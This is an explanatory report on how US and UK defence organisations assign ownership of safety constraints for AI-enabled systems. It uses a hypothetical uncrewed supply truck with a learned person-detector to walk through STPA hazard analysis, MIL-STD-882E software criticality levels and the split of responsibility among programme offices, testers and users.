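# Ownership of AI behavioural constraints in defence engineering, testing and sustainment

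## How defence organisations build, test and support AI systems

A behavioural constraint is a stated limit on what a system may do in stated conditions, which keeps it out of a hazardous state. In a military system that uses artificial intelligence (AI), a constraint might set how close an uncrewed truck may drive to a person on foot, or the area a drone must stay within. Engineers derive these limits by analysing how the system could cause harm. Testers check that the system stays within them, and the people who maintain it must keep it within them for years afterwards. These groups usually work for different organisations, on different budgets and at different times, which leaves open who must act when an AI system does something it should not.

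Public evidence on how defence organisations build, test and support AI systems is mainly American and British, because those two governments have published most. The US Department of Defense had 378 reported uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The uses that GAO examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, and some of its recent documents carry only that name. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) treats the new name as a designation secondary to "Department of Defense" under an executive order.

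### Hazard, requirement and risk acceptance

A hazard is a state of the system that, in some conditions, leads to death, injury, damage or another loss. A truck moving at speed towards a person it has not detected is in a hazardous state, even if the person steps aside. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) sets out the common method that American programmes use to identify, classify and mitigate hazards.

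A requirement is a binding, checkable statement of what a system must do or be. Engineers design to it, testers test against it, and the government uses it to accept or reject what the contractor delivers. "The truck shall be safe" is not a usable requirement because no test could show whether the truck meets it. A testable requirement could specify the truck's maximum stopping distance for a given speed, light level and type of obstacle.

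Risk acceptance is the formal decision by an authorised official to field or use a system with a known remaining risk. Under American rules, the programme manager may accept low and medium risks, the executive above the manager accepts serious ones, and the service's chief acquisition official accepts high ones. A users' representative must formally agree to the acceptance of serious and high risks. An acceptance applies only to one configuration of the system, in the operating conditions the official considered.

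### From stated need to retirement

Suppose the US Army wants to use uncrewed trucks to move water and ammunition between depots. Each truck's cameras feed a person-detector, software that has learned from labelled images to tell people from their surroundings. When the detector reports a person ahead, the truck brakes.

The using command, the part of the armed forces whose soldiers will work with the truck, identifies the need. Its staff describe the gap and how they expect to operate the vehicle, and after review this becomes a capability document. (For joint needs, a Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the older system in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the university that trains the Department of Defense's buyers.) Engineering has already started by then. The department's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), the instruction that governs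 the work, states that engineering begins when the military identifies a need and continues throughout sustainment.

The programme office then takes over. Led by a programme manager, this government team buys the system and is responsible for it throughout its life, but rarely builds anything. Its lead systems engineer and a small staff turn the capability document into a specification, which the office puts into a contract. A systems engineering plan records the main technical risks, the processes and resources for dealing with them, and the organisations involved. The contractor, a private company, employs most of the engineers who design the truck, and often also gathers the images, labels them and trains the detector. It has to deliver only what the contract specifies, so if the using command worried about people crouching behind trailers but nobody wrote that into the specification,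 the contractor has no duty to deliver a detector that finds them.

Test engineers carry out developmental testing while a system is being developed, to find faults and check the design against its requirements. They might send the supply vehicle down a closed track towards dummies at several speeds and count how often it stops in time. They follow a test and evaluation master plan, which contains the thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study of the Department of the Air Force (DAF), explains that the programme office writes this plan. The office therefore has a large say in what the engineers test for, and its schedule depends on the results.

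Operational testing checks whether the system works for its mission. An independent organisation runs it with representative users, in conditions as close as possible to combat. Soldiers might load the truck at night, with mud on the lenses and people walking in and out of its path. A vehicle that meets every contract requirement can still fail this testing, for instance if it brakes for every shrub and prevents the convoy from arriving. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this testing, advises the Secretary of Defense and reports to Congress. The Director's office issued the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual specifically for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

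In the traditional Air Force sequence that the National Academies describe, a system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes goes to the field. The service declares an initial operating capability once an ordinary unit can use the system effectively. Full capability may follow several years later, and development and testing formally end at that point.

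Sustainment covers everything that keeps the fielded system working, including repair, software updates, model retraining and monitoring. Mechanics in the command that uses the truck make the repairs they can and report the remaining faults. Product support staff in the programme office arrange parts, depot work and software changes, often through another contract with the original company. Eventually the Army withdraws the truck, and the programme office disposes of it and closes the contracts.

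Employers and budgets change along the way:

| Function | Who does the work | Whose money | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | The contractor's engineers, with a smaller government staff in the programme office | The programme's development budget, through the contract | Specification, design records and hazard analysis, to the testers |
| Developmental testing | Contractor and government test engineers | The programme's development budget | Results against the specification, to the programme manager |
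| Operational testing | The service's independent test agency, with soldiers from the using command | The agency's budget for its staff, usually the programme's for the trial itself | An evaluation of mission performance, to the officials who decide on fielding |
| Sustainment | Product support staff, depots, the contractor and unit mechanics | Mostly the service's operation and maintenance budget | Fault reports and requests for changes, to the programme office |

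The people running a programme also change. American weapon systems take an average of 12 years to reach service members, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in December 2026. A Pentagon memorandum of November 2025 set programme managers' terms at a minimum of four years, with two-year extensions, according to the law firm Wiley's *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*. A manager who served four years and one extension from the start of an average programme would leave halfway to delivery, before sustainment began.

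Parts of this arrangement are changing. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 calls for portfolio acquisition executives, senior officials who each oversee a group of related programmes and can move money between them and adjust what a system must do. It also calls for fewer people managing tests and more people running them, and tells the acquisition system to "accept more risk" for speed. The U.S. Air Force redesignated its acquisition executives accordingly in July 2026. *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Army's new executives now also decide when equipment is ready for release to units. It is uncertain how much authority the change will carry in practice. GAO found that the services' reform plans did not fully empower portfolio managers to make trade-offs, partly because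 the services were reluctant to give up control and partly because requirements, budgets and acquisition have long run as separate processes.

### Why a learned component strains the division

Some AI fits this way of working. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets aside what it calls procedural AI, meaning programs whose rules people have written. For a tester these are "just software". If the supply vehicle has a coded rule that caps its speed inside a depot, an engineer can read the rule, a tester can try values on either side of the limit, and the rule stays as it is until somebody edits it.

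The person-detector is different because nobody wrote its rules. Developers showed a model many labelled images, and a training process adjusted its parameters until errors were acceptably rare. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of inputs and outputs. An engineer cannot read the code to find out how the truck will treat a crouching mechanic, so they have to test it, and they cannot test every situation. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Results from the tests a team does run are hard to generalise, because outputs can be unpredictable, can change with small changes in the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data.

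Retraining adds a second difficulty. Suppose maintainers add images of snow to the training data after a bad winter. Retraining may shift parameters throughout the model, so a detector that now works better in snow may work worse at dusk. The change is nominally maintenance, but it can affect the system as much as a redesign, and any earlier risk acceptance applied to the old configuration. For safety-critical and mission-critical systems, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation's office recommended a new operational test before any substantive update reaches the field. The National Academies committee agreed, though it expected most later versions to need less testing than early ones. That seems reasonable for small updates, but someone still has to decide which updates are small.

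Failures also depend on the setting. The National Academies committee called it "a certainty" that deployed models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. A detector trained on people in daylight may miss a soldier under a camouflage net, which does no harm on an empty road but can kill someone in a crowded depot. The using command decides where the truck goes, but the contractor knows what the training images contained. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) makes a related point about testing, that many methods from machine-learning research are inadequate for defence programmes because one organisation, separate from the government, develops the system.

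In 2023 the National Academies committee concluded that the Air Force's established test processes, which clearly separate developmental from operational testing, fail when applied to AI. It found no standard, repeatable process in the Air Force for acquiring, testing and sustaining AI. The few examples it knew of, such as the image-analysis project Maven, were added to systems already in service, outside the usual acquisition route. The committee also criticised the lack of formal guidance. That criticism is partly out of date because the department has since published the guidebook and the operational test manual, but the division of labour has changed less.

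Two years after fielding, the supply vehicle could strike a mechanic crouching beside a trailer without anyone having broken a rule. In this hypothetical case, the contractor met a specification that mentioned only standing adults, and the developmental testers tested against it. The operational testers evaluated an earlier version of the detector. The maintainers installed the update they received, and the using command had moved the vehicle to a busier depot, as it was entitled to do. The constraint may lack an owner, a named role that must act when the vehicle breaks it and has the authority, information and money to do so.

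### The five ethical principles

The department already had a general statement of how its AI should behave. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, recommended five principles, and the Secretary adopted AI ethical principles by memorandum in February 2020. In the form that the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* gives them, they mean:

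- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, and for its outcomes.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people.
- Traceable: technical experts understand how the systems work and how developers made them, with methods and data sources open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has an explicit, well-defined domain of use, and testing covers its safety, security and robustness within that domain throughout its life.
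- Governable: systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or automatic mechanisms can disengage or deactivate them when they misbehave.

The last two principles, "reliable" and "governable", come closest to engineering. They would require someone to write down where the supply vehicle may operate and to fit a means of stopping it, but the wording does not specify who. The principles apply to the whole department, in both combat and non-combat uses, and the board expected their application to differ from one use to another.

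The department calls its approach to putting the principles into practice Responsible AI, although a January 2026 strategy changed the term's official meaning. According to GAO, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) issues guidance and oversees policy, while the military services and defense agencies carry it out and must find the staff and resources themselves. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the CDAO's organisation became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, with existing programmes to continue uninterrupted. Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that outside experts have since asked the office to publish more about itself, as the CDAO used to do. Under either name it is a central policy office, and the supply vehicle's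 specification, contract and test plan would still come from the Army's programme office.

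## How engineers derive behavioural constraints from hazards

The engineers in the Army's programme office start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to what this truck must never do in the depots where it will drive. They have to do this because a contractor cannot build to a specification that only requires the truck to be "governable".

### What a behavioural constraint is

A behavioural constraint keeps a system out of a hazardous state. A presentation from INCOSE, the professional society for systems engineers, distinguishes a system's goals from its constraints, which limit how the system can achieve those goals. The supply vehicle's goal is to deliver water and ammunition. One of its constraints is that it must not travel at 8 metres per second when a person is within 12 metres ahead of it. Goals and constraints can conflict, since a truck that stays parked satisfies every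 constraint about people but delivers nothing.

A performance target describes how well a component should work, and exceeding it is better. The Army might want the person-detector to find 98% of people at 30 metres, but would prefer 99%. By contrast, at any moment the truck either meets the 12-metre constraint or breaks it. A truck could hit its performance target and still break the constraint if the 2% of people it missed were the ones crouching beside trailers.

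Rules of engagement are orders that commanders give their personnel about when and how they may use force. They apply to a particular operation, and commanders can change them overnight. A constraint applies to the design. If the Army mounted a machine gun on the truck, the rules of engagement would govern when soldiers could fire it, while a constraint might stop the gun from firing towards a friendly position regardless of orders. Ethical principles are broader still. A test engineer could not fail a truck for not being "governable" without first deciding what the word means for trucks.

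### Losses and hazards

Engineers can derive constraints using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control that let the system exceed its limits, whereas older methods such as fault trees trace accidents to a chain of failed parts. STPA therefore suits software, which can cause an accident while doing exactly what its designers specified.

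The analysis begins with losses. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, define a loss as something of value to stakeholders that they are not willing to lose, which can include a mission or a reputation as well as a life. For the supply vehicle, the programme office and the using command might agree on these:

- L-1: a person dies or suffers injury.
- L-2: the truck, its cargo or other equipment suffers damage.
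- L-3: supplies do not arrive.

Next come the hazards. A hazard has to be a state of the whole system that designers or operators can control, that would lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings, and that nobody wants the system to enter. These conditions rule out a good deal. A mechanic crouching behind a trailer is not a hazard of the truck, because engineers cannot control where mechanics crouch. Brake failure is a cause of a hazard. A moving truck could kill someone, but the truck has to move to do its job. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the list of hazards is supposed to define what unsafe means, and they suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten. The supply vehicle needs only three here:

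- H-1: the truck moves at a speed from which it cannot stop before reaching a person in its path (L-1).
- H-2: the truck leaves the area assigned to it (L-1, L-2).
- H-3: the truck stops, or stays stopped, with nothing in its way (L-2, L-3).

Engineers get a first constraint from each hazard by inverting it. H-1 becomes "the truck must always be able to stop before it reaches a person in its path". A tester also needs a number, which engineers work out from the physics of stopping.

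Suppose the truck travels at speed *v*. It keeps that speed for a delay *t*, while the detector processes images and the brakes take hold, and covers a distance *vt*. It then slows at a constant rate *a* and covers a further *v*²/2*a*. The stopping distance is the sum:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h), with a 0.5-second delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the truck travels 4 metres before it starts to slow and another 8 metres before it stops, 12 metres in total. The constraint is therefore that the truck must not travel at that speed with a person within 12 metres.

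The 12-metre figure depends heavily on its assumptions. The stopping distance grows to 20 metres if mud or a heavy load halves the braking rate, and to 16 metres if the delay doubles to a full second. The calculation also assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the truck at 1.5 metres per second would cover almost 4 metres in the 2.5 seconds it takes to stop. Even if the person stands still, 12 metres leaves no margin, because the bumper stops exactly where the person is. A real programme would add a margin, which this example omits to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

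Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for cases where the hazard occurs anyway. If someone steps out from behind a trailer 6 metres ahead, the truck must detect them and brake as hard as it can. By the same arithmetic, though, it would still be moving at nearly 7 metres per second when it reached them. If it had been travelling at 5 metres per second, it would have stopped about 40 centimetres short. The analysis therefore produces a lower speed limit for the lanes between parked trailers, which engineers would not have found by studying the detector alone.

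At this stage, engineers write the constraints without specifying a solution, such as cameras or lidar, because choosing equipment early can rule out better designs.

### The control structure

The engineers then draw a model of who and what controls the truck, called a control structure in STPA. It is a hierarchy of controllers in which commands pass down and feedback passes up. Each controller has a way of deciding what to do and a process model, which is the information about the world that it uses to decide. A person's process model is their mental picture of the situation, and that of the truck's brake controller might be a single entry recording whether the path ahead is clear.

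The operator is at the top of the supply truck's control structure, sends the truck on its route and can order it to stop. The speed governor, which caps the truck's speed, and the brake controller are one level below. Both are ordinary coded software. The motor, wheels and brakes are at the bottom. The learned person-detector supplies feedback for the brake controller's process model but commands nothing directly, so when it misses a person, the brake controller correctly follows its rule for an empty road.

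Engineers can now divide the 12-metre limit among the parts:

| Part | What it must do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Person-detector | Report any person in the path at 12 m or more, within 0.3 s of their coming into view | Clean lenses, enough light, training images that resemble the depot |
| Brake controller and brakes | Start braking within 0.2 s of the report and slow at 4 m/s² or more until the truck stops | The detector's report, the load, the road surface |
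| Speed governor | Hold the truck to 8 m/s, and to less wherever the detector cannot cover 12 m | Speed, light level, a map of the depot |
| Operator | Keep the truck to the places and conditions that the limits assume, and withdraw it if it misbehaves | The truck's position, the state of its cameras, warnings of faults |

The shares must add up to no more than half a second. If the detector's supplier worked to the full half-second and the brake supplier to its own 0.2 seconds, both could meet their contracts and the truck would need 13.6 metres to stop. One part can also compensate for another. If the detector finds people at dusk only out to 7.5 metres, the governor can limit the truck to 6 metres per second, from which it stops in exactly 7.5 metres. That works only if someone has measured the detector's range at dusk and given the figure to whoever programs the governor.

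Drawing the structure can expose mistakes before any further analysis. Leveson and Thomas mention feedback that goes to someone with no power to act on it, and controllers who lack the information they need to choose a safe command. One such mistake would be to record a warning about dirty lenses only in the contractor's maintenance log. Leveson and Thomas also warn that when several controllers act on the same process, each may assume another will deal with a problem. An operator who knows that the truck brakes for people, for example, has less reason to watch for them.

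### Unsafe control actions and loss scenarios

Once the structure is in place, analysts ask when each command would lead to a hazard. An unsafe control action is a command, or a missing command, that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. Context matters because almost any command is safe at some time. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, gives the example of a computer shifting a vehicle into park while it is moving, a command that would be routine if the vehicle were stationary.

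A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the supply vehicle's brake command, the analysis might yield:

| Way of going wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The brake controller does not command braking at 8 m/s with a person 12 m ahead | H-1 |
| Given | The brake controller commands braking on an empty road with another truck close behind | H-3 |
| Wrong time | The brake controller commands braking a second after a person comes within 12 m | H-1 |
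| Wrong duration | The brake controller releases the brakes before the truck has stopped, with the person still ahead | H-1 |

Each entry becomes a constraint on one controller. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) uses a template in which a controller "shall provide" a command in one context and "shall not provide" it in another. Here the brake controller shall command braking whenever a person is within the stopping distance for the truck's current speed, and shall not release the brakes while the truck is moving and the person is still ahead. Analysts must not remove an entry because the truck has a backup, since the backup may also fail and the brake controller's behaviour would be unwanted even if the backup worked.

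Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, but an analysis that uses them can still be incomplete because people have to think of the contexts. The context "a person 12 metres ahead" covers a standing adult in daylight, a soldier under a camouflage net and a casualty on a stretcher. Ordinary software with a distance sensor might treat all three alike, but a learned detector may not, and the analysts cannot tell in advance which differences matter.

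The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about, in what STPA calls loss scenarios. Analysts look for reasons why a controller might issue the wrong command or why the right command might have no effect. Thomas (2024), in a later *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft landing. The lander's legs vibrated as they deployed, which produced a signal that the craft had touched down. The computer's process model then showed the craft on the ground, so it disabled the thrusters and the lander crashed. According to INCOSE, the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. No part had to break, so a search for broken parts could easily have missed the problem.

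The supply vehicle has similar scenarios. The detector may mistake a crouching mechanic for part of a trailer, so the brake controller's model shows a clear path. The detector may also detect the mechanic in one image but not the next, and the brake controller may ignore single detections because an engineer added a filter to stop the truck from braking for shadows. On wet ground, the brakes may receive a correct command but slow the truck at half the expected rate. Each scenario leads to a further constraint. For example, the filter must not add more delay than the half-second allows.

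Scenario-writing depends more on the analyst's skill than the earlier steps do. Thomas has proposed a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Some evidence suggests that the whole method transfers to learned systems. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to a model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that doses insulin, and image generators. They found that the main concepts and steps carried over but needed adapting for opaque models, autonomy and complex outputs, and that the need varied with the type of AI. The analysis also produced a traceable chain from each harm to the people able to reduce it. These three case studies, in medicine and creative work, were done by researchers developing their own guideline for the purpose. They show that analysts can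 apply the method to AI, but not how many hazards it would catch in a military vehicle.

### How the American standard grades software

STPA produces constraints but does not determine how much checking each one needs. To decide this, American programmes use the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard, MIL-STD-882E. The standard covers hazards from first identification through to tracking after the system is in the field.

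A programme first rates each hazard by the severity and probability of the accident it could cause. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost $10 million or more. The lower severity categories are critical, marginal and negligible. Probability ranges from frequent to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A further rating, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard is removed altogether, which training and warnings cannot do. A matrix combines the severity and probability ratings. A catastrophic accident is a high risk if it is occasional, a serious risk if it is remote, and a medium risk even if it is improbable. The truck's risk therefore cannot fall to low while it can still hit people.

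The standard also ranks ways of reducing risk, from the most to the least effective. The first is to remove the hazard through design, for instance by fencing off walkways so that trucks and people never share ground. The second is to change the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe, perhaps by using a slower truck. The third is to add an engineered feature such as automatic braking, and the fourth is to add warnings such as horns and flashing lights. The last is to use signs, procedures and training, which a programme should avoid relying on as its only protection against death or serious injury. Under this ranking, the programme office should consider fences and a lower speed before it relies on a learned detector. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes the standard as doing little to define which mitigations suit each level of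 risk, and proposes borrowing them from the car industry's safety standard.

Software needs separate treatment because its probability of failure is so hard to estimate. A mechanical part has a history of wear and breakage across many identical copies, whereas most software is specific to one application. The Department of Defense therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over hardware. A programme puts each software function into one of five control categories and combines the category with the severity of the worst accident. The result is a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which fixes the "level of rigour", meaning the minimum analysis and testing the programme must carry out. For accidents that could kill, the table works out as follows:

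| Control category | What the software does | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention by anything else | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or shows an operator information that calls for immediate action | 1 | As above |
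| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
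| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters to safety | 5 | None |

Less severe accidents lead to a less demanding index. For example, an autonomous function whose worst result is a lost working day has an index of 3. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing.

A failure of the supply vehicle's detector could kill someone, so its severity is catastrophic. The detector and brake controller together form an autonomous function with an index of 1, because the brake controller acts on the detector's information immediately and no other part of the truck looks for people. At 8 metres per second the truck covers 12 metres in 1.5 seconds, which leaves no realistic time for anyone else to intervene. A contractor would therefore be wrong to put the detector in the influential control category, with an index of 3, on the grounds that it only provides information.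 If the truck had one independent backup with enough time to act, the function might count as semi-autonomous, but the index would still be 1 and the programme would still have to analyse the code.

If it does not complete that work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or formally ask a more senior official to accept the risk.

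### Where a learned detector does not fit

Code analysis suits the speed governor because people wrote its rules. Reviewers can read those rules and measure how thoroughly the tests cover them by checking whether the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The person-detector's code multiplies and adds very large arrays of numbers. That code could be free of errors and the detector could still miss every crouching mechanic, so a reviewer could approve the code without learning anything about the hazard.

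Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) similarly concluded in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that a programme would probably find it impossible to complete the full level of rigour for a learned function that could cause a catastrophic accident. They considered exhaustive testing as an alternative but found the computing time prohibitive even for small systems. To find where the standard failed, they invented a system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages and giving a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophe. In the early part of the analysis, engineers could identify which functions mattered to safety and rate their severity and control as usual, whether or not a function was learned. The difficulty began when they used the index to determine what to do next.

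They also asked what it would mean to analyse the architecture or design of a neural network when even its developer has a limited understanding of how it works. Moving a learned function from index 1 to index 2 would not avoid this problem, because index 2 drops only the code analysis. The function would still need a design analysis that nobody has clearly defined.

Part of the Navy's answer was to examine the data and training instead. Nagy and Sivapragasam would have engineers justify using a learned function, then record where its training data came from, whether the data represent real conditions, and whether anyone independent will review them. Green (2023) reports in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* that later Navy guidelines set out 14 tasks across requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. For the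 supply vehicle, reviewing the data would be more useful than reading the code, since a reviewer could discover that the training images contained no crouching people. Data review would still provide less assurance than code analysis of the governor, which can establish that the governor never allows more than 8 metres per second, because even good images of crouching people do not establish that the detector will find the next one.

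The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), an advisory from its airworthiness office, warns that learned and similar functions typically fail to meet all the verification expectations for safety-critical aircraft software. It recommends that programme offices consult the service's specialists early, because such functions may need special architectures and a tailored set of standards. This advice is sensible, but it leaves each programme to negotiate its own solution. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents an effort by the safety office of the Army's aviation and missile command to adapt risk assessment so that units could receive such software quickly.

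### Lowering the control category

The Navy engineers mainly proposed avoiding the impossible analysis by giving the learned function less control. If a person or a conventional safeguard could catch its mistakes, the function would move to a less demanding category. Nagy and Miller (2021) write in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* that if engineers modify a function to involve a human, its criticality falls and "no code check is required".

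Nagy and Miller tried the idea on the same delivery robots. A screen showed the operator what each robot was doing and was predicted to do next, and let the operator take over, cancel a delivery or check the recipient's identity through the robot's camera. They wrote that an operator who lacks the knowledge to judge the algorithm's output has a "meaningless" power of approval, and they listed overreliance on the system among the possible causes of failure. In some systems a human check on the camera's identification might not be feasible, and evaluators might have to assume the risk.

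The supply vehicle is one of the harder cases. Suppose the Army adds an operator who watches the truck's cameras and can press a stop button, and who needs 1.5 seconds to notice a person and react. At 8 metres per second, the truck would need 20 metres to stop: 12 before the brakes came on and 8 after. The operator would therefore save only people who were visible from much further away than the constraint assumes. To stop within 12 metres on the operator's reactions alone, the truck would have to slow to about 5.5 metres per second. The operator would also have to concentrate on an empty road for hours, and mud on the lens would block the view of both the operator and the detector.

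The two systems also fail in different ways. The delivery robot does harm when it hands a package to the wrong person, and an operator can refuse permission before it acts. The truck's detector does harm when it misses a mechanic, and then the screen shows a clear road and there is no request to refuse. Human approval guards against commands that a system should not give, but does much less when the system fails to give a command it should. In this design, adding an operator would change the detector's category on paper without making the mechanic much safer.

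A conventional safeguard would work better, such as a separate distance sensor with a short coded rule that applies the truck's brakes whenever anything solid is within stopping distance. The sensor would not need to recognise people and would not share the camera's weaknesses. The rule's code would carry an index of 1, but engineers could do the analysis that index 1 requires. The strongest argument for the Navy proposal is that engineers would have to prove the safety of a component they can analyse adequately, rather than one they cannot.

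The safeguard can also lead to H-3, because a truck that stops for anything solid will stop for shrubs and blown tarpaulins. A single sensor might not change the index either. The redundant category requires several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition, and with only one the function would probably count as semi-autonomous and stay at index 1. Slowing the truck does not change the index by itself, because a loaded truck can kill at walking pace. But it makes every safeguard easier to build, since at 4 metres per second the stopping distance falls from 12 metres to 4. The programme office would give up delivery speed for a constraint it could verify, and the using command would have to accept slower convoys.

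### What has changed in the standard

By January 2021 the department knew that MIL-STD-882E had a gap in its coverage of AI. That month an Air Force headquarters drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking", as Green reported. The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. It left unfinished the AI criticality matrix and index, which would have done for learned functions what the existing tables do for ordinary code.

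The department did not issue that draft. It set up a working group of the services and other defence bodies. The group first had to consider whether a standard from outside government could replace the department's own. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the group identified 31 candidates, found only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and its language did not bind contractors.

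On 27 September 2023, the department issued Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E to bring in its policy on reducing civilian harm. The change defined civilian harm, listed civilian-harm requirements among those that programmes must identify and put into system specifications, and tightened some of the contractual wording. Hales lists nothing in it about AI. A programme office could use Change 1 to argue for protecting civilians who walk through a depot, but the office would still have no method for checking a learned detector.

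The fuller revision has moved slowly. The working group began looking for gaps in the standard in May 2023 and expected to need two or three months. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that the group had found 62 gaps and scheduled six meetings to review them. If the department approved a revision, the Air Force would prepare MIL-STD-882F in increments, and MIL-STD-882G would follow. The department's AI office was among the specialist groups involved. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the current version, and the U.S. Air Force (2026) still cited MIL-STD-882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May. The supply vehicle's detector gets its index of 1 from software tables that date from 2012.

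## What it means to own a constraint

Suppose the supply vehicle drives through a depot at 8 metres per second and its detector misses a mechanic 10 metres ahead. The mechanic hears the truck and steps aside. Nobody is hurt, but the truck has broken the 12-metre constraint, and someone should find out why before it happens again. The using command, the programme office, the contractor and the test agency could each say the constraint is partly theirs. They would all be right, because "ownership" covers several powers held by different organisations.

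### Four powers

| Power | What it means for the 12-metre constraint | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the constraint | Choosing the limit and writing it into the specification | The programme office, working from the using command's stated need |
| Verifying it | Finding out by test and analysis whether the truck stays within the limit | Developmental and operational testers |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Deciding that soldiers may work near the truck although the detector will sometimes miss people | The programme manager or a more senior official |
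| Changing or withdrawing the system | Retraining the detector, lowering the speed cap or parking the trucks | The programme office for the design, the using command for daily use |

Holding one power does not give someone the others. A tester who discovers that the detector misses crouching people cannot lower the truck's speed. The official who accepts the risk may never learn whether it has grown. Even the power to change or withdraw the system is split. A depot commander can park the trucks the same day but cannot change their software. The programme office can, but it may need months.

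The working definition of an owner is a named role that must act when the system breaks the constraint and has the authority, information and money to do so. Of the four powers, only the power to change or withdraw the system is essential to ownership. Other people can choose the 12-metre figure, test the truck against it and sign for the remaining risk, but the truck can keep failing to detect mechanics until someone changes or withdraws it.

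The duty begins when the truck breaks the constraint, which may be long before anyone gets hurt. If it began only with an injury, nobody would have to act on the near miss in the depot.

Each part of the definition guards against a different failure:

- Without a duty, people who could act are free not to. A unit mechanic who notices that the truck brakes late can report it or get on with the day's repairs.
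- An owner without authority can only watch and complain. This is the position of a safety adviser whose warnings go to a manager with a delivery date.
- If information is missing, the owner signs for a system that exists only on paper. A programme manager who never hears that the trucks have moved to a busier depot has no reason to reconsider the speed cap.
- Lack of money leaves only the cheap options. A programme office that cannot pay for retraining can restrict the truck, park it or ask someone to accept the risk, and acceptance disrupts deliveries least.

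The definition specifies a role rather than a named individual because people change jobs, and rather than an organisation such as the Army because a specific person has to answer questions. Britain's Ministry of Defence names senior officers for responsible AI, which at least identifies whom to contact.

### Four senses of responsibility

Ownership here concerns what someone must do in future. After an accident, people usually ask who caused it, who should pay and who deserves blame, and they often use the word "responsible" for all three. Researchers in engineering, law and philosophy at the University of York distinguish four senses of the word, adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023).

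Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the only or most important one. One suggested test is whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. If the truck hits a crouching mechanic, the gap in the training images passes this test, and so might the decision to move the truck to a busier depot.

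Role responsibility covers the tasks and the moral and legal duties that come with a position. Legal responsibility means being liable to punishment or to pay compensation. Negligence is the main route to compensation in common-law countries. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty.

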